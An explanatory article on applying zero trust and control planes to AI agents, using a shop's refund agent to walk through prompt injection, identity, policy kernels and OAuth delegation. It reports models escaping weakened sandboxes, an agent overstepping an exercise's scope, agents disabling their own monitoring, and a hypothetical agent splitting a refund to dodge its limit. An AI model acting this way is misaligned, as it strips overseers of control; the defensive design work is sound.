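# Zero-trust architecture for AI agents and self-hosted control planes

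## Zero trust, and why AI agents are hard to fit into it

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which an organisation decides each access request on current evidence, even if the request comes from inside the company network or follows one that was approved. The approach was developed around employees, laptops and servers, but organisations now also give access to AI agents. These are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. An agent may hold a working credential for a customer database, or permission to pay out money, while it reads text written by strangers.

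AI agents are an awkward fit for zero trust because the usual checks verify who is making a request and whether they are allowed to make it, but reveal much less about why they are making it. An agent that acts on an attacker's instruction in an email still makes requests under its own name, with valid credentials.

### From the network perimeter to the single request

The oldest ideas in zero trust date back to at least 1975, when computer scientists described the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. The purpose was to limit damage from accidents and errors as much as from attacks. Under a companion principle, complete mediation, authority must be checked on every access to every object. Designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check are therefore suspect, because the authority may have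 changed since.

Corporate networks mostly developed differently. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) traces how companies came to focus on defending the boundary of their private networks. In 1983, a group of high school students known as the Milwaukee 414s got into US Department of Defense networks, and in November 1988 the Morris worm slowed the entire internet. Companies that connected their own networks to the internet therefore put a firewall at the boundary to isolate the machines inside from threats outside. Anyone who got past the firewall, with or without permission, could often move freely inside the network.

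In 2003, senior security managers at several large corporations founded the Jericho Forum to campaign against this reliance on the perimeter. In its May 2007 "commandments", the forum accepted that boundary firewalls might continue to provide basic protection, but said individual systems and data would have to be able to protect themselves. It added that an asset is easier to protect when the protection is closer to it. Spencer and Pizio caution that defenders of the perimeter were less naive than later accounts portrayed them, and that a US military project called Black Core was moving in the same direction as the forum at the time. The forum closed in 2013, when Dobson and Hietala (2013), writing for the standards body The Open Group, declared its mission accomplished.

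John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the name "zero trust." *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) introduced it as a model of information security. The title alludes to an old saying in the trade. According to Forrester, security staff wanted a network like an M&M, with a hard crunchy outside and a soft chewy centre. Zero trust instead assumes that all traffic is untrusted. ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025) traces the term to the 2010 report, while Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* dates the concept to 2009 and gives its slogan, "Never trust, always verify."

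### The NIST model

In August 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the reference model that most later work builds on, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), as Special Publication 800-207. *Zero Trust Architecture* defines zero trust as a collection of ideas meant to "minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions". Under this model, defenders treat the network as already compromised.

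In the model, a subject asks for a resource. The subject may be a person, an application or another non-human entity, usually in combination with a device. The resource may be data, a computing service, or a piece of equipment such as a printer. Two components stand between them:

- The **policy decision point** decides whether to allow the request. Inside it, a policy engine weighs the organisation's rules against the available evidence, and a policy administrator issues the orders that follow from the decision.
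- The **policy enforcement point** sits in the path of the request and carries the decision out. It opens the connection, monitors it and closes it.

The enforcement point receives a request first and passes it on for a decision. If the policy engine approves, the policy administrator generates a credential for that session and signals the enforcement point to let the session start. If the engine later withdraws its approval, the administrator has the connection shut down. These messages travel on a control plane, separate from the data plane that carries the application's traffic.

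The evidence can be broad. Rose and colleagues mention the account, the software versions on the device, the time and place of the request, reports of attacks in progress, and deviations from the subject's usual behaviour. They condense the approach into seven tenets, which they call an ideal that few organisations will meet in full:

1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource.
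2. Secure all communication, wherever on the network it starts.
3. Grant access to each resource per session, with the least privilege that the task needs.
4. Decide by a policy that takes account of the current state of the subject, the device and the surroundings.
5. Monitor the security of every device and system the organisation owns or works with.
6. Authenticate and authorise strictly before allowing access, and reassess while the access lasts.
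7. Collect information about systems, traffic and requests, and use it to improve the policy.

Some implicit trust remains even after these measures, as it does in an airport. Passengers go through one security checkpoint and then move around near the gates, where everyone is treated as trusted. Rose and colleagues call such an area an implicit trust zone. The checkpoint can't impose any further controls on people who have passed it, so the zone should be made as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to the aircraft.

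Two qualifications in the NIST text matter a good deal for agents. Access is granted "per session", but the check on the requester may have taken place only "sometime recently". The tenets also cover only work inside an organisation or with its partners, not anonymous or consumer-facing processes, because a company cannot impose its internal policies on its customers. An agent that answers customers' emails is only partly within that scope.

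### Agents, tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot look up an order or move money. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program that supplies a goal and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. A tool call is model output that names one of these tools and fills in its inputs, for example to query a database or refund a given amount on a given order. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the program stops it.

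Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. Before MCP, developers tended to write a separate connector for each pair of application and service. Under MCP, a service such as an order database sits behind an MCP server, and the agent's program contains an MCP client. The client requests the list of available tools, the server returns their names, descriptions and input formats, and the client then sends calls and receives results in a common format. The protocol standardises this exchange, but somebody still has to write and enforce the policy that determines whether a particular refund should go ahead.

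An online shop might run a customer-support agent that reads incoming emails, looks up orders, answers customers and may refund up to €100 on its own. Larger refunds go to a member of staff.

| What the agent reads | What it can do | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Emails from anyone who knows the support address | Choose the next steps on the strength of the message | A stranger's text steers everything the agent does afterwards |
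| Order records, with names, addresses and purchases | Look up an order | The agent collects personal data about customers who have nothing to do with the case |
| The order in question and the shop's refund rules | Refund up to €100 without approval | Money goes to a fraudster in many refunds, each below the limit |
| The email thread and the results of its own lookups | Reply to the sender | Personal data leaves the company, and nobody can call it back |

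Least privilege deals with part of this table. The agent doesn't need to change prices or read staff salaries, so the shop should not give it credentials that allow either. But it does need to issue refunds, and it could issue 200 refunds of €95, a total of €19,000, without any single refund exceeding its authority. Security practitioners have therefore added a principle of least agency, which also limits what an agent may do with its access, how often, and with how much human review. Examples include a daily limit on total refunds and a rule that a person must approve a second refund to the same customer.

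### Why a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Before each run of the model, the surrounding program assembles a single sequence of text. For the support agent, this contains the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's email and the results of any lookups so far. The program converts the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and the model computes a likely continuation from all of them together. Developers mark which part came from whom and train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than the contents of an email, but the model learns that preference as a tendency. No mechanism inside it stops the words of an email from influencing its next action, and the agent would be useless if one did, since it needs the email to identify which order to look up.

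Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type database code into a web form, and a carelessly written program would pass it on as part of a command. The remedy was to send the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as code. Language models have no equivalent, because instructions and data are both ordinary language and arrive through the same channel. "Please refund order 48213" can be a legitimate request in one email and part of a fraud in another.

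An attacker exploits this through prompt injection, placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the shop's systems or a conversation with the agent. The text can be hidden in an email, a web page or an attached invoice, in white letters on a white background. It can also be in a tool description from an untrustworthy MCP server, since the model reads that too. Better training makes these attacks fail more often, but an attacker who can send a thousand differently worded emails needs only one to work. A defense that fails on only a small share of messages therefore gives less assurance than an access-control system normally does.

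### Neither a user nor an ordinary program

Access-control systems have long dealt with two kinds of subject, human users and ordinary programs. Human users log in, are responsible for what they do, and work at human speed. Ordinary programs run under service accounts, and their code fixes in advance which requests they can make. If a payroll program needs to read one table and write one file, an administrator can grant only those permissions and treat any other request as a fault.

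An AI agent has features of both a human assistant and ordinary software. Like an assistant, it acts on somebody's authority, such as the shop's when it issues a refund or, arguably, the customer's when it looks up that customer's order. But it cannot be held responsible for the consequences, and an attacker can repeat the same trick without making it more cautious. It runs at the speed of software but chooses its own steps. Two emails with the same complaint may lead to different sequences of tool calls, and the developer could not have listed every possible sequence in advance. It is therefore hard to grant exactly the permissions a job needs, because those needs become clear only during the job. Administrators are then tempted to grant every permission the agent might conceivably need.

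Untrusted text makes matters worse because whoever writes an agent's input has some influence over how the agent uses its authority. A payroll program does not change its behaviour because a name field contains a persuasive sentence. Security engineers have long called the general problem the confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate powers that a less privileged party tricks into misusing them. Someone with no technical skill can trick an agent this way.

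### A hijacked agent passes every identity check

A hijacked agent has valid credentials but follows an attacker's instructions. Suppose a customer emails the shop about a late parcel, and hidden text in the email claims that a supervisor has approved a €95 refund on each of the customer's last twenty orders. The agent treats this as an instruction and makes twenty tool calls.

Each call passes the checks at the policy decision point. It comes from the genuine agent, on the machine where the agent normally runs, over an encrypted connection. The agent has permission to use the refund tool, the order exists and the amount is below €100. Every component works as designed, so the enforcement point lets all twenty calls through and the shop loses €1,900.

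A stolen password is often easier to detect or block than a hijacked agent. Rose and colleagues list stolen credentials and insider threats among the dangers to a zero trust architecture, but a thief with a password often logs in from an unfamiliar device or an unusual place, and may lack the required second factor. A hijacked agent has the correct device, location and credentials because it is still the legitimate agent, like an employee deceived by a forged memo. Making it authenticate again doesn't help, and replacing its credentials only gives new ones to the same agent, which may still have the attacker's text in its context.

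Zero trust has a partial answer. The NIST model allows evidence other than identity, so a policy engine can take into account unusual behaviour such as twenty refunds to one customer within a minute. A single fraudulent refund of €95 is harder to detect because it looks like every other refund that day. The origin of the instruction would reveal the fraud, but an ordinary tool call doesn't record it. Much of the work on adapting zero trust to agents involves supplying this missing evidence or limiting the harm from a wrong decision.

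### Overstepping with no attacker present

Agents can also exceed their authority when nobody has tampered with their input, usually because a forbidden step would help them finish the task. The best evidence comes from tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent's code can reach.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gave Anthropic's Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Something outside the sandbox would have helped with each task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misaligned behaviour far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%.

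Narrower figures accompanied the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, a report for the trade publication Help Net Security, models working in a deliberately weakened sandbox used credentials or files from outside it at these rates:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
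| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

These percentages count the use of outside credentials or files, while the range of a fifth to a third counts reaching outside, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The fall from 39% to about 3% is a large improvement within a few months. The testers designed the scenarios in both sets to be tempting, and neither set predicts how often an agent would overstep in ordinary office work. Pogorelec also reports that Mythos 5.2 more often said it suspected a test than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

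Overstepping has already had effects outside the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber-misuse safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic also reported that an outside tester saw the later Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files beyond its environment, an incident the company rated low in severity.

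The support agent could do something similar. A customer with a justified complaint is owed €130, which is more than the agent may refund, and the employee who could approve it has gone home. The agent, which has been instructed to resolve complaints promptly, issues two refunds of €65 instead.

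## What a control plane for agents does

A control plane is a set of systems, separate from the agent, where organisations keep the agent's rules and the means of changing them. The agent's own program is a poor place for these rules because the model chooses the program's next step and may treat a limit as an obstacle. For example, a rule against splitting a €130 refund into two of €65 works only if something outside the agent adds up the payments and can block the second one.

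### Where the term comes from

Network engineers divide a router's work into a data plane and a control plane. The data plane looks up each packet's destination in a table and sends the packet out through the matching port, often millions of times a second. The control plane exchanges messages with other routers about which networks they can reach and works out what the table should contain. Software-defined networking later separated the two further by having a central controller compute the tables for many switches, which only forward packets.

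Kubernetes, an open-source system that Google released in 2014 for running software across many machines, is divided the same way. Its control plane stores a description of what should be running, assigns each program to a machine and replaces programs that fail. The programs run on other machines. If the control plane goes down, they usually keep running, but administrators can't start, move or reconfigure anything.

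Agents do their work on the data plane, which carries their model calls, tool calls and the data in them. This includes the support agent's order lookups and refunds. The control plane handles the €100 limit, the record that the agent exists and the order to shut it down.

Vendors use the term more loosely. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* places agents in the data plane with a control plane above them, but its list of control-plane capabilities also includes routing requests, storing agents' memory and retrying failed actions. For Kubiya, which sells a platform for running agents, the control plane is mainly an orchestrator that assigns tasks to worker programs and tracks them to completion. Akuity's *The Agentic Control Plane for Enterprise Software Delivery* (2026), an invitation to a product demonstration, uses the term for a gateway through which every agent request passes. Redpanda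 sells much the same features, including access rules and a kill switch, as an *Agentic Data Plane*. Other products are little more than dashboards that show what agents have done but can't prevent it.

For zero trust, a narrower definition of the control plane is more useful: the systems that register agents, issue their identities, set and distribute policy, collect records and stop agents. A gateway, the proxy that an agent's calls pass through, belongs to the data plane even when the same vendor supplies both the gateway and the control plane. In the NIST model, the policy decision point is on the control plane, though an organisation may run copies of it beside its gateways to make decisions faster.

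### The parts, and what fails without them

An agent registry lists every agent with its version, purpose, permitted systems and a named owner. Without a registry, a company can't say how many agents it has, and an agent built for a Christmas sale may keep its database access for years. The owner should be a person rather than a team mailbox, since someone may have to decide outside working hours whether to switch the agent off. In a survey cited by IBM, which sells products for this purpose, 94% of enterprises said the uncoordinated spread of AI was increasing complexity and security risk.

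The identity issuer gives each running agent a credential that other systems can verify, and keeps a list of the credentials it has issued. Companies without an issuer tend to let several agents share a service account. Every log then shows the same name, and revoking one agent's access stops them all. Akuity instead authenticates each request as the user who connected the agent. This ties the request to a responsible person, but the log must also identify the agent, or nobody can tell its actions from the user's.

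The policy store holds rules such as the €100 limit, their earlier versions, and the names of the people who changed them. It also has to deliver the current version to every decision point and confirm that it arrived. If developers write the limit into each agent's code instead, a cut from €100 to €50 reaches only some agents. Poor distribution causes the same problem. If one of three gateways still runs last month's rules, an attacker who keeps retrying will eventually reach that gateway and get the old limit.

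Agents also need a catalogue of approved tools and models. It lists each tool's server, version, description and accepted inputs. A changed description can carry a prompt injection, so the catalogue can also store a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved text, and the gateway blocks the tool if the text changes. Without a catalogue, a developer can connect the support agent to an MCP server that nobody has examined, or a model provider's update can change the agent's behaviour without anyone at the shop noticing.

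Requests that need a person's decision wait in an approval queue. Each entry lists the exact tool call, the evidence for it, the people who may approve it and a deadline. Teams without a queue often handle approvals in a chat channel, where a "yes" isn't tied to a particular order or amount. Otherwise, they authorize the agent to issue large refunds too, because they have no other way to get them paid.

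The record store collects identities, calls, decisions, approvals and results, and links them by case number. If these records are kept in separate systems, an investigator may, for example, find a valid refund in the payment system and a complaint in the mail system, and have to guess how they are connected.

The last part, the stop switch, keeps the list of suspended agents and sends it to the issuer, which stops renewing their credentials, and to the gateways, which refuse their calls. It also ends the agents' running processes. Without one, staff have to find the right machine and every credential an agent holds while the agent keeps running. Changing a password may not be enough, because a session that is already open can remain valid after the change.

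### One refund, from email to payment

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp from order 48213 arrived broken and asks for her €60 back. A complete control plane would handle the case as follows.

| Step | What acts | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives and the support program opens a case | The registry confirms that the agent is active, and the identity issuer gives it a credential for this case | Case number, email, agent version, expiry time of the credential |
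| The program sends the shop's instructions and the email to the model | The model gateway checks the model against the catalogue | Model version, input and output |
| The model requests order 48213 | The tool gateway asks the decision point, which allows the lookup because the order carries the sender's address | Tool call, decision, rule applied, policy version |
| The model requests a €60 refund | The decision point checks the amount, earlier refunds on the order and the day's total, then allows the call | The figures checked and the decision |
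| The refund goes to the payment service | The gateway adds the payment credential, which the agent never holds, and a unique refund number | Payment reference and time |
| The agent writes to the customer | The gateway checks that the reply goes to the original sender | Text and recipient |
| The case closes | The issuer ends the credential, and the record store closes the file | Closing time and outcome |

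Anyone can forge a sender's address, so an address that matches the order is weak evidence that the customer sent the email. The payment service should return money only to the card or account that paid for the order. A forged email might still trigger an unjustified refund, but the forger couldn't receive the money.

The unique refund number guards against a more ordinary fault, which is paying the same refund twice after a crash. Programs that recover from crashes often repeat a step when they can't tell whether it succeeded. Kubiya guarantees that each step runs at least once, so its documentation requires steps to be safe to repeat. A refund is safe to repeat only if the payment service recognises the number and doesn't issue a second payment.

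The file also supplies some of the evidence missing from an ordinary tool call by linking the payment to the email the model had read. If that email contained hidden instructions, an investigator can find them. The link doesn't prove that those instructions caused the refund, since the model might have made the same call without them. The file also contains customers' names and letters, which gives attackers a reason to target the record store.

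For a refund of €130, the gateway holds the call in the approval queue. The employee should see the email itself and the amount from the order database, because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive summary. Her approval covers only this order and amount, and expires after a day. Before paying, the gateway runs the checks again, since a colleague may have refunded the order in the meantime. Splitting the refund into two payments of €65 doesn't avoid approval, because the decision point counts earlier refunds on the same order. The second request brings the total to €130, so the decision point sends it to the queue.

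### Three documented designs

WSO2 Agent Manager is an open-source control plane under the Apache 2.0 licence. WSO2 announced a beta version in May 2026, according to nate (2026) in *The Hidden Cost of Self-Hosted Agent Control Planes*, who writes for the competing vendor Zuplo but still calls the capabilities real. Customers can also host Kubiya's commercial platform themselves. The third design comes from a September 2026 research paper, *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, in which Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), who work for the vendor SuperAgentX AI, propose and test a prototype of a "policy kernel" that runs outside the agents and decides on their actions.

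| Part | WSO2 Agent Manager | Kubiya | Unified Policy Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent registry | Manages agents from several frameworks; no named owner described | Lists agents by team and environment; no named owner described | None for agents |
| Identity issuer | Issues and revokes an identity for each agent | Tokens for users and keys for services; no separate agent identity described | Relies on an outside system |
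| Policy store | Rules for tool servers, model output and token use | Rules for the organisation, environment, team or agent | The centre of the design |
| Tool and model catalogue | Tool-server rules, but no catalogue described | Model registry, with rules on permitted tools | Standard names for actions, but no list of approved tools |
| Approval queue | None described | Pauses a task and keeps its state | Treats approval as a possible result of every decision |
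| Record store | Traces of model and tool calls | Task histories, costs and policy decisions | Audit entries that name the rule applied |
| Stop switch | Credential revocation and live intervention | Cancels a running task | Blocks single actions; no switch for a whole agent |

An organization that adopted any of the three designs would have to add at least the named owner, which it could keep in an ordinary staff database. A missing identity issuer is a more serious gap, because policy decisions and records both depend on knowing which agent made a request. WSO2's design is the strongest of the three on identity and the weakest on approvals, though the entries for WSO2 and Kubiya are based on product descriptions, not tests.

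The system Raghav and colleagues describe first converts each request into a common form that records the requester, action, resource and circumstances. The kernel compares this with every rule, rather than stopping at the first match, and returns "Allow", "Deny" or "Approve". It returns "Deny" if no rule matches. "Approve" suspends the action until a person decides. The result can carry obligations, such as writing an audit entry or removing personal data before the text reaches a model.

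The support agent would need one rule that allows refunds and another that requires approval for refunds above €100. A €60 request matches only the first and goes through. A €130 request matches both, and the kernel returns "Approve" because the stricter result applies. An attempt to change a price matches neither, so the kernel refuses it.

In the formal model, however, each rule also has a priority, which the kernel compares before strictness. A high-priority "Allow" would therefore override a lower-priority "Deny". Someone who can set priorities could disable a prohibition without changing its text, so a reviewer has to check each rule's priority as well as its wording.

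The prototype returned the expected result in all nine basic tests, which included conflicts between rules. In a larger benchmark of 1,400 scenarios from seven fields, including banking and healthcare, its accuracy was 94.1%. It made roughly 80 wrong decisions, and the overall score doesn't separate harmless refusals from actions the kernel should have blocked. Speed was less of a problem. The median decision took about 3 milliseconds with 1,000 rules and 17 with 5,000, although the slowest 5% took more than 108. An add-on that finds and removes personal data added about 2.4 seconds on average.

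In the prototype, a language model also translates a user's written request into the common form. The application supplies the user's identity separately, so text in the request can't forge it. The model could still misread the requested action, though. Raghav and colleagues show one successful translation and call for a broader test. The support agent doesn't need this step because its refund call already contains the tool, order and amount, which ordinary code can convert.

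In every such design, the kernel governs only the actions that pass through an enforcement point, a limit that Raghav and colleagues call mediation completeness. If the payment service still accepts an old key from a forgotten configuration file, a program that finds the key can issue refunds without the kernel making a decision, so the default "Deny" never applies. The researchers recommend listing every path by which an agent can affect something outside its boundary, then marking each as controlled, blocked or an accepted risk.

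### Why the control plane is the most valuable target

An attacker who hijacks the support agent gets refunds of up to €100 and whatever customer data the agent can read. If he can edit the policy store, he can raise the limit to €100,000 for every agent in the company. Access to the issuer would let him create his own agent with valid credentials, and access to the record store would let him delete the traces. Kubernetes concentrates power in the same way, since write access to the database behind its control plane amounts to full control of everything the system runs.

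Read access to the tool for writing access policies can be enough to help an attacker because, as Rose and colleagues point out, the tool reveals which accounts are worth compromising. They also warn that an administrator with access to the rules can cause harm by mistake. A misplaced decimal point in a refund limit would reach every gateway within minutes through the same system that keeps policy consistent.

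Agents also need to stay out of the control plane. If an agent can change its policy, edit its records or turn off its monitoring, those controls last only until the agent removes them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

The ban has to cover indirect routes too. A coding agent with no login to the policy store may still be able to edit the repository that the store loads its rules from. A help-desk agent that resets passwords could reset an administrator's. An agent that may create other agents could give a new one more authority than it has. Raghav and colleagues recommend that agents have no access to the kernel, policy store or records as ordinary resources, and that the records accept additions but reveal any later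 alteration. They also advise against relying only on identity claims produced inside the agent's environment, since a compromised environment could produce false ones.

An optional extension to the design lets an agent ask in advance whether the kernel would permit an action, so that it can plan accordingly. A hijacked agent could use the same service to learn the limits, so Raghav and colleagues propose restricting the number of questions and withholding the names of the rules. A favourable answer does not authorise the action, and the gateway decides again when the real call arrives.

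Companies may also want AI agents to help administer the control plane. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose et al., 2020) called the authentication of such software administrators an open issue. It warned that an attacker could trick one into granting access, and that the software might log in with a simple key where a human would need a second factor. An agent can reasonably draft a policy change or point out an unused permission, but a person should apply the change.

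### Safeguards for people who change the rules

Administrators need separate accounts for the control plane and shouldn't use them for email or web browsing, so that a malicious attachment opened in an everyday account doesn't give an attacker access to the policy store. The control plane accounts should require a hardware security key, and nobody should store the credentials for these accounts on a machine where an agent runs.

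Policy changes should be reviewed and cryptographically signed. An administrator writes the proposed rule as a text file, and a colleague compares it with the old version and tests it on past requests. A signing service then signs the approved version. Each gateway verifies the signature before loading the file. It also rejects any version older than the one it has, because an attacker could resend an old, looser policy that still has a valid signature. The signature proves that the approved text arrived unchanged, but it doesn't prove that the rule is well written.

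Two people must approve the most dangerous changes, such as raising a payment limit, adding a tool that moves money, shortening how long records are kept or switching off monitoring. Neither approver may be the agent's only user, and one person may not act for both. The control plane must enforce these rules, because a written procedure won't stop someone who has stolen one administrator's account. Two-person approval is weaker when colleagues approve each other's requests without checking them, so a company should reserve it for changes rare enough that approvers will review them carefully.

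Stopping an agent should be easier than starting it. One employee on duty should be able to suspend the support agent immediately, since a needless stop only slows the shop's replies for a few hours. Restarting it can require a second person who has looked at the reason for the stop.

### When the control plane is unreachable

In a strict zero trust system, the decision point must approve access to every resource, so its failure can halt the whole company. Rose and colleagues note that an attacker could flood it with traffic, or a hosting provider could take it offline by accident. They recommend running the policy components in several places, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The organisation still has to choose in advance what its gateways do when the decision point doesn't respond.

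A gateway that loses contact with the control plane can block every call (failing closed) or let every call through (failing open). Failing open is hard to defend for an agent with access to money, because an attacker could remove the controls by cutting the connection. A compromise is for the gateway to keep applying its cached policy, the last signed set of rules it received, for a limited time.

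Cached rules can still stop a €130 refund, but they don't include a stop order issued after the connection failed. A suspended agent might therefore keep working until the cache expires. If the gateway accepts cached rules for 30 minutes and allows at most five refunds in that time, a missed stop order can cost the shop no more than €500. The gateway must count the refunds locally because it may be unable to reach the system that keeps the daily total.

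The choice should depend on the action rather than the agent. For the shop, a reasonable division would be:

| Action | During an outage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send a fixed acknowledgement to a customer | Continue | The text contains no order data |
| Look up the order in an open case | Continue on cached policy for 30 minutes, with a limit on lookups | A mistaken lookup exposes little, and staff need the information |
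| Refund up to €100 | Hold | The customer can wait, and the shop may not recover a wrong payment |
| Refund above €100 | Hold | The employee can't see the approval queue |
| Start an agent, add a tool or raise a limit | Block | The gateway can't verify the change, and an attacker may have caused the outage |

In some settings, blocking an agent's action is more dangerous than allowing it. An example policy from Raghav and colleagues covers an agent at a liquefied natural gas terminal. When validated sensors report a leak, the agent may stop the gas transfer on its own, but it needs a control-room supervisor's approval to restart it. During an outage, the emergency stop has to work from rules stored on site, while the restart can wait.

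A failed record store raises the same question even if the decision point still works. In the Unified Policy Architecture, an allowed action fails if a mandatory obligation, such as an audit entry, can't be completed. Raghav and colleagues make this the default for security-critical obligations, with exceptions only for named policies. A gateway can reduce the disruption by storing entries on its own disk and sending them later, which is enough for order lookups. For refunds, the shop might prefer to wait until the record store recovers, because an attacker who took over the gateway could erase the only copy. The paper leaves to future work how several kernels in different places should keep their rules consistent and handle failures.

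After an outage, the gateway should fetch the list of suspended agents first, then the current policy, and only then send the held refunds for a new decision. If it released them based on an earlier check, it might pay out for an agent that the shop had suspended during the outage.

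## Giving an agent an identity and limited authority

A control plane can hold the support agent to its €100 limit only if other systems can tell which requests come from the agent. Developers in a hurry often prevent this by giving the agent an employee's password or a permanent key to an entire service. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes such credential sharing as a common pattern that leaves gaps in accountability. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it.

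An organisation can do this in four steps:

1. Register the agent, with an owner and the widest permissions it may ever receive.
2. Prove that the program asking for a credential is the registered one.
3. Issue a credential that expires within minutes or hours.
4. For each task, issue a token that covers only that task and identifies the person the agent is working for.

The agent registry handles registration. A workload identity system can supply the proof and the credential, and OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, can supply the task token.

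### Proving which program is running

A program normally proves its identity with a secret, but somebody has to deliver that secret first, and if another secret protects the delivery, that one has to be delivered too. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) avoids this by relying on facts that the machine and its operating system can confirm. It gives the program a workload identity, which belongs to a running program instead of a person. SPIRE is open-source software that implements the SPIFFE specifications.

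The support agent's identity might be `spiffe://shop.example/support-agent`. The first part is the shop's trust domain, meaning the systems that rely on the same issuer, and the shop chooses the rest. SPIRE issues a credential for this identity as follows:

1. An administrator writes an entry on the SPIRE server that lists the properties a program must have to receive the identity. For example, it must run in the support department's part of the Kubernetes cluster, from a software image with a particular cryptographic fingerprint.
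2. A helper program on each machine contacts the server and proves which machine it is on. In a cloud data centre it can present a document signed by the cloud provider. On the shop's own hardware, a security chip can answer a challenge from the server. (SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an agent, though it contains no language model.)
3. The server sends the helper the entries for programs that may run on that machine.
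4. The support program starts and connects to the helper through a local channel, without a password. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end, and asks Kubernetes which image that process came from.
5. If the answers match the entry, the helper gives the program a certificate signed by the server, the matching private key, and the public certificates it needs to verify other programs.
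6. The helper replaces the certificate before it expires, by default after an hour.

When the support program connects to the tool gateway, each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. A thief who copies only the certificate can't use it, but one who also copies the key can pose as the agent until the certificate expires.

An attacker who controls the operating system can defeat these checks by giving the helper false answers. The fingerprint also covers only the program around the language model. It doesn't cover the model itself, which often runs in a provider's data centre, or the emails that the agent reads. SPIRE would detect that someone had replaced the support program, but it would keep renewing the certificate of a hijacked agent.

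Ten copies of the support program would normally match the same entry and receive the same identity, so an investigator also needs a case number to tell their actions apart. NIST researchers Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* whether the descriptive data in an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task. The identity company Spruce Systems (2026) responded by proposing that both identity and capabilities be attached to the environment where the agent runs, as an operator would attach storage or network access. The simplest arrangement for the shop is to give the agent a permanent name, so that records from different months can be compared, and temporary credentials for its work.

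### Acting as an employee or on her behalf

The SPIFFE certificate proves that a request comes from the support agent, but it doesn't show which customer or employee the request concerns. OAuth 2.0 can add this information. An authorisation server issues access tokens, which programs send with their requests to other services. RFC 8693, an extension from 2020, defines token exchange, in which a program submits one token and receives another with different contents.

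Suppose an employee has logged in to the support system and asks the agent to settle the case of the broken lamp. The support program sends the authorisation server her token as the "subject token" and its own credential as the "actor token", along with the service it wants to reach and the permission it needs. The server checks both tokens against its rules and returns a new one. RFC 8693 allows two kinds of result:

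- With impersonation, the new token contains only the employee's identity. The refund service can't distinguish the agent's requests from hers.
- With delegation, the token contains both identities, so the refund service can see that the agent is acting on the employee's behalf.

Delegation suits agents much better than impersonation. If the employee may refund up to €500 and the agent up to €100, the service can apply the lower limit. Her records stay separate from the agent's, and the shop can suspend the agent without locking her out. With impersonation, she might be held responsible for a refund she never saw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes how commenters asked NIST for the same separation, so that people can authorise specific tasks without exposing their main credentials to the agent.

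A simplified token for the €60 refund could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-authorisation-server",
  "sub": "employee-27",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/support-agent" },
  "aud": "refund-service",
  "scope": "refund:create",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "refund", "case": "7391", "order": "48213", "max_eur": 60 }
  ],
  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

| Field | Meaning | What the refund service does with it |
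|---|---|---|
| `iss`, issuer | The server that issued the token | Verifies the signature with that server's public key |
| `sub`, subject | The employee whose authority the agent is using | Checks that she may issue refunds |
| `act`, actor | The agent making the request | Applies the agent's own limits and records its name |
| `aud`, audience | The one service that should accept the token | Rejects the token if another service is listed |
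| `scope` | The general kind of action | Refuses anything else, such as a price change |
| `authorization_details` | The case, order and highest amount | Compares them with the refund request |
| `exp`, expiry | A time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:05 UTC on 5 December 2026 | Rejects the token from then on |

The server signs the token, so nobody can raise the amount without invalidating the signature. But anyone who intercepts the token can read it, so it shouldn't contain the customer's name or letter. The program can also present the token several times before it expires, so each refund still needs its unique number.

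The `authorization_details` field comes from another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests. An ordinary scope such as `refund:create` would let the agent refund any order, but this field can limit the token to one order. If the hidden text in a customer's email then made the agent request twenty fraudulent refunds of €95 each, the refund service would pay at most one of them, and the shop would lose at most €95 instead of €1,900.

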